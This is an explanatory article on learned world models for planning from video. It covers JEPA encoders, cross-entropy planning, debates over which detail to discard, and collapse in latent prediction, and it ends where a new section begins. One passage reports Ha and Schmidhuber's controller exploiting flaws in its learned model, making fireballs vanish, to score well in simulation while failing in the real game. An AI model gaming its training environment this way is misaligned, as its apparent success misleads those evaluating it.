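# Learned world models as compressed representations of video, and whether they support planning

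## What a world model is and how a system plans with one

A world model is a learned system that predicts what will happen next in an environment and, in most versions, what would happen if an agent took a particular action. The environment might be a video game, a road, or a table with a robot arm above it, and the agent is whatever acts there. With a good enough model, an agent can compare the predicted results of several actions and carry out the most promising one. Engineers have long written such predictors by hand, as physics simulators, but a world model learns from recordings, usually video plus a log of the actions a person or robot took during filming.

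Video contains far more detail than most decisions need, and researchers disagree about how much of it a world model should predict. Some train models to predict every pixel of future frames. Others, of whom the computer scientist Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate, train a model to turn video into a compact description of objects and motions and to predict only that description. LeCun calls this design the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

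People use the term "world model" loosely. 蒋 (2026), in the Chinese magazine feature *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, reports that Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute complains that people now apply it to whatever current AI systems lack. Technical work needs a narrower meaning. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in the sense that matters for planning, a pair of neural networks consisting of an encoder and a predictor.

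### Encoder, predictor and rollout

The encoder takes an image or a short clip and outputs a list or grid of numbers, the representation. The space of all possible representations is called the latent space ("latent" means hidden). Representations vary greatly in size. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) encodes each frame as 192 numbers. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, turns each frame of 256 by 256 pixels into a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers in every cell, or about 360,000 numbers in total. The frame itself has only 197,000 colour values, so a "compact" representation can contain more numbers than the image it represents. Any compression comes from the encoder leaving out details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, which no model could forecast anyway.

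The predictor takes a representation and an action and outputs the representation of the next moment. Writing $o_t$ for the camera frame at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $z_t$ for the representation, the whole model is two lines:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t)$$

The hat marks a prediction. The predicted representation and the encoding of a real frame are in the same space, so a program can subtract one from the other. Training reduces this difference, with extra precautions against collapse, a failure in which the encoder gives nearly the same output for every input. During planning, the same subtraction measures how far a predicted outcome is from a desired one. Many world models also have a network that predicts a reward, a number scoring how well the task is going. The JEPA models that Terver and colleagues study don't have one, so planning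 with them uses distance to a goal instead.

To predict more than one step ahead, the program feeds the predictor's output back in as its next input, together with the next action, and repeats. This process is called a rollout. Any error in the output is fed back too. If the predictor multiplies any error in its input by 1.5 at each step, a 1 mm error grows to about 7.6 mm after five steps. Terver and colleagues show that errors generally grow exponentially in this way, which is one reason planners look only a short way ahead.

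### Where the idea comes from

AI researchers usually trace the idea to *The Nature of Explanation* (Craik, 1943). Craik, a Scottish psychologist, proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions, which lets it try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arise. For example, an engineer can work out in thought whether a bridge will bear a train, without building bridges to see which collapse. The model need not look like the thing it models. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was made of pulleys on levers, but its output rose and fell with the water. It had to match the tide only "in the aspects under consideration at any moment", so a model can leave out other detail. Craik also warned that any working model is an analogy and will break down somewhere.

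Researchers began applying the idea to neural networks around 1990. *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (Schmidhuber, 1990) described two networks, a controller that chose actions and a model that learned to predict the controller's future inputs, including those that signalled pain or reward. Schmidhuber then froze the model and used it in place of the environment to train the controller to reduce the predicted pain. The two networks could also learn at the same time, but Schmidhuber warned that the controller might then keep repeating the same silly actions, so the model would never learn the effects of any others. In the same year, *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990) used a chain of learned models to improve a proposed plan before running it, rather than to train a controller.

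The phrase "world model" became common after *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) showed the scheme working from raw pixels. Its encoder compressed each frame of a car-racing game to 32 numbers. Unlike a JEPA, the encoder learned by reconstruction, meaning that a second network had to reproduce the frame from those numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, predicted the next frame's 32 numbers. The encoder and the recurrent network learned from 10,000 runs of random driving, without information about the score. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a controller with 867 weights, compared with more than 4 million in the encoder's network.

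The full system averaged 906 points over 100 tracks, where 900 counts as a solution and the best earlier result was 838. When the controller received only the 32-number code, without the recurrent network's memory, it averaged 632 and wobbled off the track on sharp corners. A slightly larger controller raised that to 788. So some of the gain came from learning to predict, not just from compressing the picture. But the racing controller never rolled out alternative actions to look ahead. It reacted to the current code and the predictor's memory, so the result is evidence about useful features more than about planning.

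### One planning step, with numbers

Planning proper works as follows in the JEPA line. The program receives the current camera frame and a goal image, a picture of the desired outcome, and encodes both. It samples a set of action sequences at random. For each one it rolls the predictor forward from the current representation to the end of the sequence, then scores the sequence by the distance between the last predicted representation and the representation of the goal. Maes and colleagues use the squared distance:

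$$C = \lVert \hat{z}_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in the plan, $z_g$ is the encoded goal, and lower scores are better. The search changes only the actions and keeps the networks fixed.

One round of random guesses rarely contains a good plan, so the program refines them by the cross-entropy method, which dates to Reuven Rubinstein's work in 1997. It draws every action from a bell curve, keeps the best-scoring sequences, adjusts the centre and width of each curve to match those sequences, and samples again. In the version that Assran and colleagues use, the curves start at mean zero and variance one, and after several rounds the final means are the plan. The robot executes only the first action, then the camera takes a new frame and the search starts over.

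In a simple example, a gripper slides along a line. It starts at 0 cm, and the goal image shows it at 20 cm. The encoder outputs a single number, the position, and the predictor adds each move to it. A plan is two moves. Both bell curves start with a mean of 0 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The program samples five plans per round and keeps two.

| Round | Plan | Move 1 | Move 2 | Predicted end | Squared distance to goal |
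|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (kept) | +12 | +4 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | B | −5 | +9 | 4 | 256 |
| 1 | C | +8 | −11 | −3 | 529 |
| 1 | D (kept) | +4 | +8 | 12 | 64 |
| 1 | E | −13 | −2 | −15 | 1,225 |
| 2 | F (kept) | +12 | +7 | 19 | 1 |
| 2 | G | +9 | +5 | 14 | 36 |
| 2 | H | +5 | +8 | 13 | 49 |
| 2 | I (kept) | +10 | +8 | 18 | 4 |
| 2 | J | +4 | +4 | 8 | 144 |

After the first round the survivors are A and D. Their first moves average 8 cm and their second moves 6 cm, with spreads of 4 and 2 cm, and those figures set the curves for the second round. All five new plans now head the right way. The survivors F and I average to a first move of 11 cm and a second of 7.5 cm, for a predicted end at 18.5 cm. (That is slightly worse than plan F by itself. The method returns the average of the survivors, which need not beat the best of them; more rounds would close the gap.)

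If the gripper slips during the 11 cm move and travels only 9 cm, a robot that made the second planned move anyway would stop at 16.5 cm. Here, the system encodes the new frame as 9 and searches again with 11 cm to go, so the new plan can correct for the slip. Control engineers call this method of planning several steps, executing the first and planning again model predictive control. Maes and colleagues execute the first few actions before replanning, so their system reacts later but uses less computation. Even this toy search called the predictor 20 times to choose one move.

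The example is easy because its representation is the position, so a smaller distance in latent space always means the gripper is closer to its goal. A trained encoder doesn't guarantee this. Even when latent distance matches physical distance, a wall between the gripper and the goal may mean that the right first move leads away from the goal, and a search that only takes steps that reduce the distance gets stuck. Terver and colleagues saw this in two-dimensional navigation tasks, where planners that followed the gradient of the distance did very poorly and the cross-entropy method, which samples widely, did much better. Among the four search methods they compared, the cross-entropy method was the best overall when it scored plans by straight-line distance. They also report that a model may accurately predict the results of many actions in sequence and still fail at planning, so accurate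 prediction alone doesn't show that a representation is useful for choosing actions.

### Three uses of a world model

Planning at the moment of action, as in the gripper example, requires running the model for every decision. The other main way to choose actions with a world model is to train a policy, a network that maps the current situation straight to an action, on rollouts inside the model. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, illustrates the difference with PlaNet, which searched for actions as it went along, and its successor Dreamer, which trained a policy on imagined trajectories. Once training ends, the policy runs without the model, so each decision takes little compute, but the policy has absorbed the model's errors.

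Ha and Schmidhuber ran into this with a second game, in which the player dodges fireballs. Their controller trained entirely inside the learned model and was then tested in the real game. At first it found ways of moving that made the model's fireballs vanish or never appear, which did not work in the real game. Trained in a nearly deterministic version of the model, the controller survived about 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps there but only 193 in the real game, worse than the 210 that random moves achieve. Ha and Schmidhuber then added randomness to the model's predictions, which made its flaws harder to exploit. The score inside the model fell to 918, but the score in the real game rose to 1,092, well above the 750 that counts as a solution. The controller worked even though the encoder did not reproduce the correct number of monsters.

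A planner has the same problem, since a search for low scores will also find action sequences that look good only because the predictor is wrong about them. This is presumably part of why limiting the search helps. Assran and colleagues limit each sampled robot action to about 13 cm of movement because larger actions are rare in the model's training data.

The remaining use is simulation for testing. Measuring how often a new robot policy succeeds normally requires a company to set up and staff physical test stations. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin et al., 2026) surveys attempts to run the policy inside a video-generating world model instead, where the model generates the next frames from each action and an evaluator counts successes. The same models can produce extra training data. They also generate impossible events, such as objects vanishing, so success in such a simulation is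 weak evidence that the policy will work on a real robot.

What a world model must output depends on which of these jobs it does. A simulator used to test a policy has to produce images, because the policy takes camera images as input. A planner that compares representations doesn't need the model to output images, so the argument for discarding detail is most likely to hold there.

### Frozen encoders and probes

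Video without action labels is plentiful and robot recordings are scarce, so researchers often train an encoder on unlabeled video and then freeze it, keeping its weights fixed while they train other parts on top. Assran and colleagues trained an encoder on more than a million hours of video, froze it, and then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to model the effects of a robot arm's actions.

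A probe is a small model that researchers train on a frozen representation to test what information it contains, such as the angle of a block on a table. If the probe succeeds, the representation contains that information, but a planner that relies on distances in latent space may still use it poorly.

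## The case for discarding detail, and the views against it

Every encoder discards some detail, and LeCun argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) that it should discard a great deal. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was at Meta when he wrote the paper. He has since left to found AMI Labs, which raised $1 billion, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), so he now has a commercial stake in being right.

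### LeCun's argument, step by step

The case for discarding detail starts from the claim that much of what a video contains is unpredictable. LeCun's examples in 2022 were the texture of a carpet, leaves moving in the wind and ripples on a pond. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026) covers a September 2026 keynote in which he used the example of a camera filming the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether someone out of shot walks in, and the current frame contains no information about that. This example is stronger than the ripples because a bigger network might predict ripples a little further ahead, but it still couldn't predict a visitor without any evidence of one.

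A model can deal with uncertainty by giving each possible outcome a probability, as language models do for the next word. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that this fails for video because nobody knows how to compute a probability distribution over all possible frames. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word pieces outputs 100,000 probabilities. A video model could not output one for every possible frame. A frame of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible frames has more than 473,000 digits.

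A model that gives one best guess has a different problem when more than one future is possible. Suppose a car reaching a fork turns left half the time and right the other half. A network trained to minimise squared pixel error does best by predicting the average of the two futures, which is a half-transparent car on each branch. LeCun's 2026 lecture slides from Brown University cite blurry predictions from a paper he co-wrote in 2016.

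Predicting frames is possible despite both problems. Most current video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until one plausible video remains. They never compute the probability of every frame, and their output is sharp. LeCun's claim in the Brown slides that token-based generative models "simply do not work" on data like video therefore looks too strong, at least if it extends to generators of this kind. The objection that predicting frames wastes capacity still stands. A generator can draw convincing ripples, but they won't match those on the real pond, and the network has used capacity on them that it could have used on the boat.

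LeCun's next premise is that a plan depends on only a few variables. For the car at the fork, he lists its position, orientation and velocity, and calls the roadside trees and the texture of the sidewalk irrelevant. In the interview with Manyika he compares this to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, amount and temperature. The law ignores the position and velocity of every molecule, and a litre of air contains about 25 billion trillion of them. His other example, the planets, shows that a good abstraction sometimes rearranges information instead of deleting it. Some planets seem at times to move backwards across the sky, which is hard to describe if the Earth is fixed and easy if the Earth also orbits the Sun.

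The number of variables also depends on how far ahead the system looks. Drivers can predict their car's exact path for only a few seconds, but they can predict roughly when they will arrive at the end of a trip. LeCun therefore proposes a stack of models, with detailed short-range prediction at the bottom and coarse long-range prediction at the top.

He concludes that a model should predict in a space where the encoder has already removed excess detail. The 2022 training recipe has two opposing goals, to keep as much information about the video as possible in the representation and to make the representation of the future easy to predict from that of the present. An extra input $z$ covers what remains uncertain, such as whether the car turns left ($z=0$) or right ($z=1$), and training limits how much information $z$ can carry.

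The premises don't fully support this recipe. The premise about planning concerns what a task needs, but the recipe removes whatever is hard to predict, whether or not a task needs it.

### Three meanings of "irrelevant"

LeCun often treats these ideas as one. In the Brown slides, he writes that JEPAs can ignore "irrelevant and unpredictable details". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives the example of a driver, who must anticipate other cars but not the position of individual leaves. Leaves are a convenient example because they are irrelevant in every sense. Nobody can predict their positions, the driver can't influence them, and the trip doesn't depend on them.

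In general these are separate properties. A detail is *unpredictable* if the model can't forecast it from what it has seen. It is *unaffected* if nothing the agent does will change it. It is *unneeded* if knowing it would not change which action is best. Driving has an example of every combination:

| Detail | Predictable? | Affected by the driver? | Needed by the driver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
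| The car's shadow | Yes | Yes | No |
| The next bend in the road | Yes | No | Yes |
| The brickwork of a building ahead | Yes | No | No |
| A skid on a patch of ice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spray from the tyres | No | Yes | No |
| When a traffic light will change | No | No | Yes |
| Leaves on a roadside tree | No | No | No |

An encoder that discards everything unpredictable loses the traffic light and the skid along with the leaves, but keeps the brickwork. One that discards everything the driver can't affect loses the traffic light and the bend. Only the criterion in the last column correctly separates what to keep from what to discard in every case, and applying it requires knowing the goal.

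Whether latent prediction would drop a traffic light depends on how far ahead the model predicts. Suppose the light changes at irregular intervals, every 30 seconds on average. A tenth of a second later it will show the same colour in about 299 cases out of 300, so keeping it in the representation adds almost no prediction error. Several minutes later, red and green are almost equally likely. If the encoder represents red as 0 and green as 1, the best guess is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25, which the encoder could remove by dropping the light. But training also rewards the encoder for keeping information, and $z$ could absorb the uncertainty, so the outcome also depends on how heavily training weights each part.

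LeCun saw this problem in 2022, when he wrote that the design of the encoder and predictor implicitly determines what the representation keeps. He suggested adding small networks that must predict variables known to matter for a class of tasks. His proposed system also has a "configurator", a module that would prime the encoder and world model for the task at hand. He still held this view at a 2026 workshop. According to *Panel Discussion*, a set of notes on the closing session, he expected that generic pressure to carry information would not be enough and that some bias toward the right kinds of features would be necessary.

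The workshop panel also discussed what an agent can affect. Shirley Ho of the Flatiron Institute asked how a model could tell, from video without action labels, which changes the agent had caused. LeCun answered that nobody knows how to do this reliably. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio added that even recorded actions give only a partial answer. Drivers control their own car, must model other cars that they don't control, and needn't model road debris. (Even that example depends on the debris, since a mattress in the lane is well worth modelling.)

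### Predicting the pixels anyway

The main reason to keep pixels is that nobody knows in advance which details a future task will need. A cleaning robot needs carpet texture, which LeCun treats as noise, to find a stain. Training a model to reproduce whole frames pushes it to represent the stain even if no one foresaw the cleaning job. Randall Balestriero of Brown University, who has built JEPA models with LeCun, also sees the difficulty. He said in 蒋's magazine feature that the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the information a model extracts is useful.

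Majumdar (2026), in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, gives the fullest practical case. Majumdar, a roboticist at Princeton, found LeCun's argument convincing until he worked on using Veo, Google's video generator, to test robot policies. He now thinks that video models have several advantages:

- The training task is unambiguous. A video model must predict the next frames, whereas "predict what is predictable" invites collapse.
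- Researchers can measure progress with standard scores of image quality. A JEPA's training error doesn't necessarily track how well the model works in use.
- Another AI model can look at several generated videos and throw out the unrealistic ones.
- Video models can serve as simulators for testing robot policies, and researchers can edit the first frame to see how a policy copes with a new object or background.
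- Film and social media companies will pay for better video models whatever happens in robotics, much as video games paid for the depth cameras that robots later used.

The arguments about inspection are good but have limits. A person or model watching a generated video can spot a cup that vanishes, but will have much more trouble noticing that a cup slides 3 cm too far, which can ruin a grasp. An image-quality score would miss that error too.

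Majumdar acknowledges that in early 2026 all the video models used in robotics sometimes produced objects that duplicated, disappeared or changed shape after passing behind something, and that their quality declined after 20 to 30 seconds at most. He still expects them to dominate robotics for two or three years, because most robot tasks are short. Over about five years he would bet on JEPAs becoming a critical component, since predicting pixels over minutes or hours seems to him very hard and unnecessary. His main doubt about JEPAs is whether predictable features are also the useful ones for robots. His best evidence for JEPAs is DINO, an image encoder that learned without labels and does well on many vision tasks.

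The two camps are also closer than LeCun's slogans suggest. Danijar Hafner, who led Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, said in 蒋's feature that his system learns from pixels but makes its predictions in an abstract space. Ha and Schmidhuber's racing model did the same in 2018. Training an encoder to reproduce frames and predicting future frames during planning are separate choices, so evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the other.

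### Keeping only what affects reward

If relevance depends on the goal, a model could learn what is relevant from the goal directly. In reinforcement learning the goal is expressed as a reward, and a value function estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. On this view the encoder should keep a detail only if it changes the expected reward or value. Theorists have exact versions of this rule. It gives the right answers for the driving table, keeping the traffic light because running a red light lowers the expected reward and discarding the brickwork even though it is easy to predict.

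Keeping only the detail that affects reward is the only one of these views that defines "unneeded" precisely. One objection is that goals change. Suppose a robot earns a reward for putting any mug on a tray. Colour never affects the reward, so the encoder can drop it. If it does, and the owner later asks for the red mug, the encoder and everything trained on top of it must be retrained. Rewards are also scarce, whereas every frame of unlabelled video gives the model something to predict.

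LeCun wants reinforcement learning to play a small part. In the Brown slides he advises using it only when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome, to correct the world model or the "critic", a network that predicts future costs. At the workshop, according to *Panel Discussion*, he said that an agent without a world model would have to drive off a cliff thousands of times to learn that the cliff is dangerous. But his critic is close to a value function, and training on task-relevant variables, as he suggests, also makes the representation depend on the goal. The remaining disagreement is mostly about order, with LeCun wanting general prediction first and goals later. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* leaves open whether physical understanding requires a world model or could be encoded in a value function.

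### Building objects in

LeCun expects a system to learn the concept of objects through prediction. In his account, a system that learns to predict how a scene looks from a slightly different viewpoint will learn to represent depth. Depth reveals the edges where one object hides another, and from there the system can learn that hidden objects still exist. He draws on the way infants seem to acquire such concepts over their first year.

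Other researchers would build objects into the model from the start. The model might have a fixed set of slots, each a vector that describes one object, or it might be a program that lists objects and simulates their physics. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, argues for probabilistic programs, code that includes random choices and so can represent uncertainty about a scene. Supporters of this approach argue that people already know the world contains things that persist and move as wholes, so making a network learn this from scratch wastes data. A model with a permanent entry for each cup is also much less likely to lose track of one behind a box, a failure Majumdar reports in video models. The description is also small. Position, orientation, velocity and spin take 13 numbers per rigid object, so ten objects need 130 numbers, compared with 196,608 for the frame.

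Object-based representations are weak on things that don't come in rigid pieces, such as water, smoke, cloth or a heap of sand. What counts as one object also depends on the task. A robot carrying a bunch of grapes can treat it as one object, but a robot picking off the rotten ones cannot. In 蒋's feature, Tenenbaum answers that people have many world models and switch among them to suit the task. LeCun hypothesizes nearly the reverse, that the brain has a single engine and reconfigures it for each task.

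### Acting without predicting

Some researchers doubt that an agent needs explicit predictions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 1991 that "the world is its own best model", a line that *No World Model, No General AI* discusses. A robot that can look again has less need to remember or forecast. Agents that learn a policy without a world model have since done well on many tasks. Such an agent can still have a rich representation of its surroundings, as *Beyond LLMs* points out, but it uses the representation to pick a response without computing what would happen next.

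The best argument for this view is that planning takes a model into situations its training data doesn't cover. According to *Panel Discussion*, Alessandro Lazaric said on the workshop panel that a policy with enough training data will also cope with a new cliff, while a world model with limited data still fails once the search goes outside that data. Bengio proposed that models estimate their own uncertainty, so that the planner can avoid regions where it is high.

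LeCun replied that the best policy for all possible goals takes exponentially more bits to store than a world model. Suppose a map has 1,000 places with four possible moves from each. A table of where every move leads has 4,000 entries, while a table of the best move from every place to every destination has a million. If a goal can be any set of places to visit, there are $2^{1000}$ goals, and the number doubles with each place added to the map.

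The comparison assumes that the policy stores its answers. A policy could instead search the map when it receives a goal, and such a policy takes hardly more space to describe than the map. So the argument counts against policies that answer in a single pass through a network, the usual kind in robotics, and Bengio defended this version of it. The argument has little force when there is only one task. The panel concluded that the disagreement depends on whether there is one task or many, because Richard Sutton's older arguments for learning without a model assumed a single task.

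In LeCun's 2022 proposal, an agent first plans an unfamiliar task with the world model, then trains a policy to imitate the plans, and afterwards uses only the policy. He and the advocates of direct policies may build similar systems for routine work, but they disagree about how the system should handle a task it hasn't learned yet.

### A loose term

Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "world model", which Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, calls a buzzword without an agreed definition. Among the definitions she quotes, one covers any internal representation that simulates part of the outside world, while another requires the representation to preserve causal structure to the extent the agent's tasks require. She also describes a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that ranks models by the questions they can answer. A look-up table of facts about the solar system gives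 only the facts stored in it. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. Only a simulator can show what would happen if the Sun were 5% heavier.

On that scale, a video generator that continues a clip but accepts no actions is an orrery, because a planner can't use it to compare one action with another. Leiphone counts four rival camps that use the label "world model": video generators, systems that build consistent 3D scenes, physics simulators for training robots, and JEPAs. LeCun writes in the Brown slides that world models should not be video generators, "world simulators" or digital twins, and he reserves the term for models that predict the outcome of an action in an abstract space. That definition is useful for planning, but it also makes his own design, JEPA, the only real world model.

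*Critiques of World Models* (2025) offers a way to avoid the argument over the name by splitting the design of a world model into choices about data, representation, architecture, training objective and use. Two teams can then agree on one choice and disagree on another, as Hafner and LeCun do.

### Claims that evidence could test

"Discard irrelevant detail" is too vague to be wrong. Several more specific claims could be:

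- An encoder trained by latent prediction keeps the positions and motions of objects, and also keeps things that are hard to predict but matter, such as the colour of a traffic light. Probes can check both.
- With the same data and computing power, predictions in latent space stay accurate for longer than predictions of pixels. If LeCun is right, the gap should grow as rollouts get longer.
- Shrinking a representation does little harm to planning until it removes something the task needs.
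- A single representation works for tasks that nobody had in mind during training. People who favour reward-based models should expect it to waste capacity on details that no task needs, and people who favour pixels should expect it to fail when the task depends on a fine detail.
- Objects emerge from prediction without built-in slots, and they persist when something hides them.
- After learning from the same recordings, a system that plans does better on unfamiliar tasks than a policy that acts directly, on real robots as well as in simulators.

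## How compact representations are learned from video

How researchers train an encoder largely determines whether it keeps details such as the position of a cup or the colour of a traffic light. In latent prediction, networks learn to predict the representation of a hidden part of a clip from the rest, so they need no human labels. The original V-JEPA, described in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), learned only from this task, without text or pixel reconstruction. Assran and colleagues then built V-JEPA 2 by training larger models on more video in much the same way.

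### Predicting the hidden parts of a clip

One training step of V-JEPA 2 starts with a clip of 16 frames, each 256 by 256 pixels. The program divides the clip into patches 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames deep, which makes 2,048 patches. It then proceeds as follows:

1. The program drops blocks of patches and gives the rest to the encoder, which outputs a list of numbers for each visible patch.
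2. It adds a placeholder for each missing patch. The placeholder marks only the patch's position in the frame and in time.
3. The predictor takes the visible representations and the placeholders and outputs a predicted representation for each missing patch.
4. A second copy of the encoder processes the complete clip. Its outputs for the missing patches are the targets.
5. The program measures the difference between predictions and targets and adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

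As a formula, with $x$ for the visible part of the clip, $y$ for the whole clip, $\Delta$ for the placeholders and $M$ for the set of hidden patches, the quantity that training reduces (the loss) is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \big\lVert \mathrm{pred}(\mathrm{enc}(x), \Delta)_i - \mathrm{sg}\big(\overline{\mathrm{enc}}(y)_i\big) \big\rVert_1$$

The double bars with a subscript 1 add up the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. The "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which means that the program treats the target as a fixed number when it works out how to change the weights. The bar over the second encoder marks it as a slow copy, whose weights $\bar\theta$ are a running average of the main encoder's weights $\theta$:

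$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\,\bar\theta + (1-m)\,\theta$$

If $m$ is 0.999, for example, each training step moves the copy a thousandth of the way towards the current encoder.

The predictor at this stage does not receive actions as input. It fills gaps in recordings, so it can learn how scenes usually look and change, but not what would happen if a robot did something different.

The largest V-JEPA 2 encoder has about 1 billion weights, and its training set of 22 million clips and images includes more than a million hours of video. Assran and colleagues compared versions of the encoder by freezing each one and training probes on it for six recognition tasks. Increasing the data from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy by 1.0 point, enlarging the encoder from 300 million weights to 1 billion added 1.5, and training almost three times as long added 0.8. Longer, higher-resolution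 clips brought the total gain to 4.0 points, for an accuracy of 88.2% and about a quarter fewer errors. Choosing the data carefully mattered at least as much as adding more, since a 300-million-weight encoder scored 1.4 points higher when trained on filtered YouTube videos than on unfiltered ones.

Assran and colleagues trained on short, low-resolution clips for most of the run and switched to longer, higher-resolution ones at the end, which cut the training time by a factor of about eight. Using the longer, higher-resolution clips throughout would have taken about 60 years on a single graphics processor.

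### Recovering local detail

V-JEPA 2 recognises actions well, but its representation of any one patch contains little information about what is in that patch. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) traced this to the loss, which covers only hidden patches. The representation of a visible patch affects the loss only as an input to the predictor, so the encoder can use it to store information about the whole scene instead of that patch.

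Mur-Labadia and colleagues address this by applying the loss to visible patches too. This creates a new shortcut, since the predictor receives each visible patch's representation and can nearly copy it to the output. They therefore give most weight to visible patches near a hidden one. The weight is $\lambda/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest hidden patch, so a patch four blocks away gets half the weight of an adjacent one. They also phase in the new term.

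The extra loss made the features much more local but much worse at recognising actions. Action recognition recovered after a second change, which makes the predictor match the slow copy's output at four depths of the network. Three of these are intermediate layers, where local information is easier to keep. The table shows the segmentation and action recognition scores after each change. Segmentation means labelling which object each part of an image belongs to, and its score measures overlap with the correct regions, out of 100.

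| Version of the model | Segmentation overlap | Action recognition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 recipe, 300 million weights | 22.2 | 72.8 |
| + loss on visible patches | 33.8 | 62.5 |
| + targets from four layers | 38.6 | 72.1 |
| + 142 million images in place of 1 million | 40.8 | 72.6 |
| + separate input layers for images and video | 41.4 | 72.6 |
| + 2 billion weights | 47.1 | 76.1 |
| + higher resolution at the end | 47.9 | 77.7 |

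The two changes to the loss account for about 16 of the 26 points gained in segmentation. They did not improve action recognition, where all the gains came from more data, a bigger network and higher-resolution video. The benefit may also depend on the rest of the training setup. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) reports that adding the visible-patch loss alone to a different method, trained on still images, lowered every score. That method already predicted several layers at once, so the two teams agree on predicting several layers.

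### How latent prediction collapses

There is an easy way to make a latent prediction loss zero without learning anything. In LeWorldModel, Maes and colleagues use the simplest version, the squared difference between the predicted and the real next representation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

If the encoder outputs the same 192 numbers for every frame, the predictor can make perfect predictions by repeating them. But the model is then useless for planning, because the distance to the goal is zero whatever the robot does. Training can also approach this state gradually, because halving every number in the representation cuts the squared error to a quarter without improving the predictions.

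Collapse can be partial. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse, in which all outputs are nearly identical, from dimensional collapse, in which they vary along only a few directions. An encoder with 192-dimensional outputs might in effect use only ten dimensions. Dimensional collapse is harder to notice because the model still distinguishes some scenes.

Both kinds come from the pressure to discard unpredictable detail, which is also what makes the method attractive. If nothing opposes that pressure, the representation loses everything else too. The methods below differ mainly in what they use to oppose it.

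### A slow copy or a fixed target

V-JEPA 2 counters collapse with a slowly updated copy of the encoder and a stop-gradient. Each training step adjusts only the main encoder and the predictor, so it can't reduce the loss by moving the targets towards the predictions. The copy, which produces the targets, is then updated by averaging in the main encoder's weights.

This makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the loss would still be zero if the encoder and its copy both produced a constant. Maes and colleagues note that the procedure doesn't in general minimise any well-defined quantity, and theorists understand only partly why it works. Balestriero and LeCun compare the field's safeguards against collapse to a game of Whac-A-Mole and call the resulting training brittle. The targets also keep changing during training, so the loss can fall because the predictions improve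 or because the targets become less informative, and researchers must run separate tests to learn which.

A target that never changes avoids these problems. *Rethinking JEPA* describes a two-stage method in which an encoder first learns by reconstructing pixels. Its weights are then frozen, and a new encoder learns to predict the first encoder's representations of hidden patches. The new encoders did better than V-JEPA 2 for the same amount of computation, even when the first encoder was small and mediocre. So latent prediction doesn't need a slowly updated copy of the encoder, though this method prevents collapse by first predicting pixels, which LeCun wants to avoid. DINO-WM, a world model that Maes and colleagues use for comparison, takes its fixed targets from DINOv2, an image encoder already trained on 142 million images. DINO-WM trains only a predictor, so its representation can't adapt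 to the task.

### Penalties on variance and covariance

Another approach is to write the requirement into the loss. A variance penalty punishes the encoder whenever one of its outputs hardly changes from one input to the next. For a representation with $D$ numbers it is, in simplified form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \max\big(0,\; 1 - \mathrm{std}(z_d)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{std}(z_d)$ is the standard deviation of output $d$ over a batch, the group of examples processed together. A constant output receives a penalty of 1, and an output with a standard deviation of 1 or more receives none. This stops complete collapse, but all 192 outputs could still be copies of one another, so a covariance penalty discourages any two outputs from rising and falling together.

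These penalties are the core of PLDM, an earlier world model that also learns its encoder and predictor together from pixels and actions. Its loss has seven terms: prediction, variance, covariance, smoothness between consecutive frames, variance over time, covariance over time, and the error of a small network that infers the action. That leaves six weights to set, and trying just three values for each would take 729 training runs. Maes and colleagues tried 256 settings on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, and used the best one in every environment. That setting gave two terms a weight of zero, including the one for inferring the action. The original PLDM experiments used weights tuned separately for each environment, so comparisons with this version may understate what PLDM can do.

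The covariance penalty can also miss redundancy between outputs. If one output is $x$, distributed symmetrically around zero, and another is $x^2$, their covariance is zero even though the second adds no information.

### Matching a bell curve in every direction

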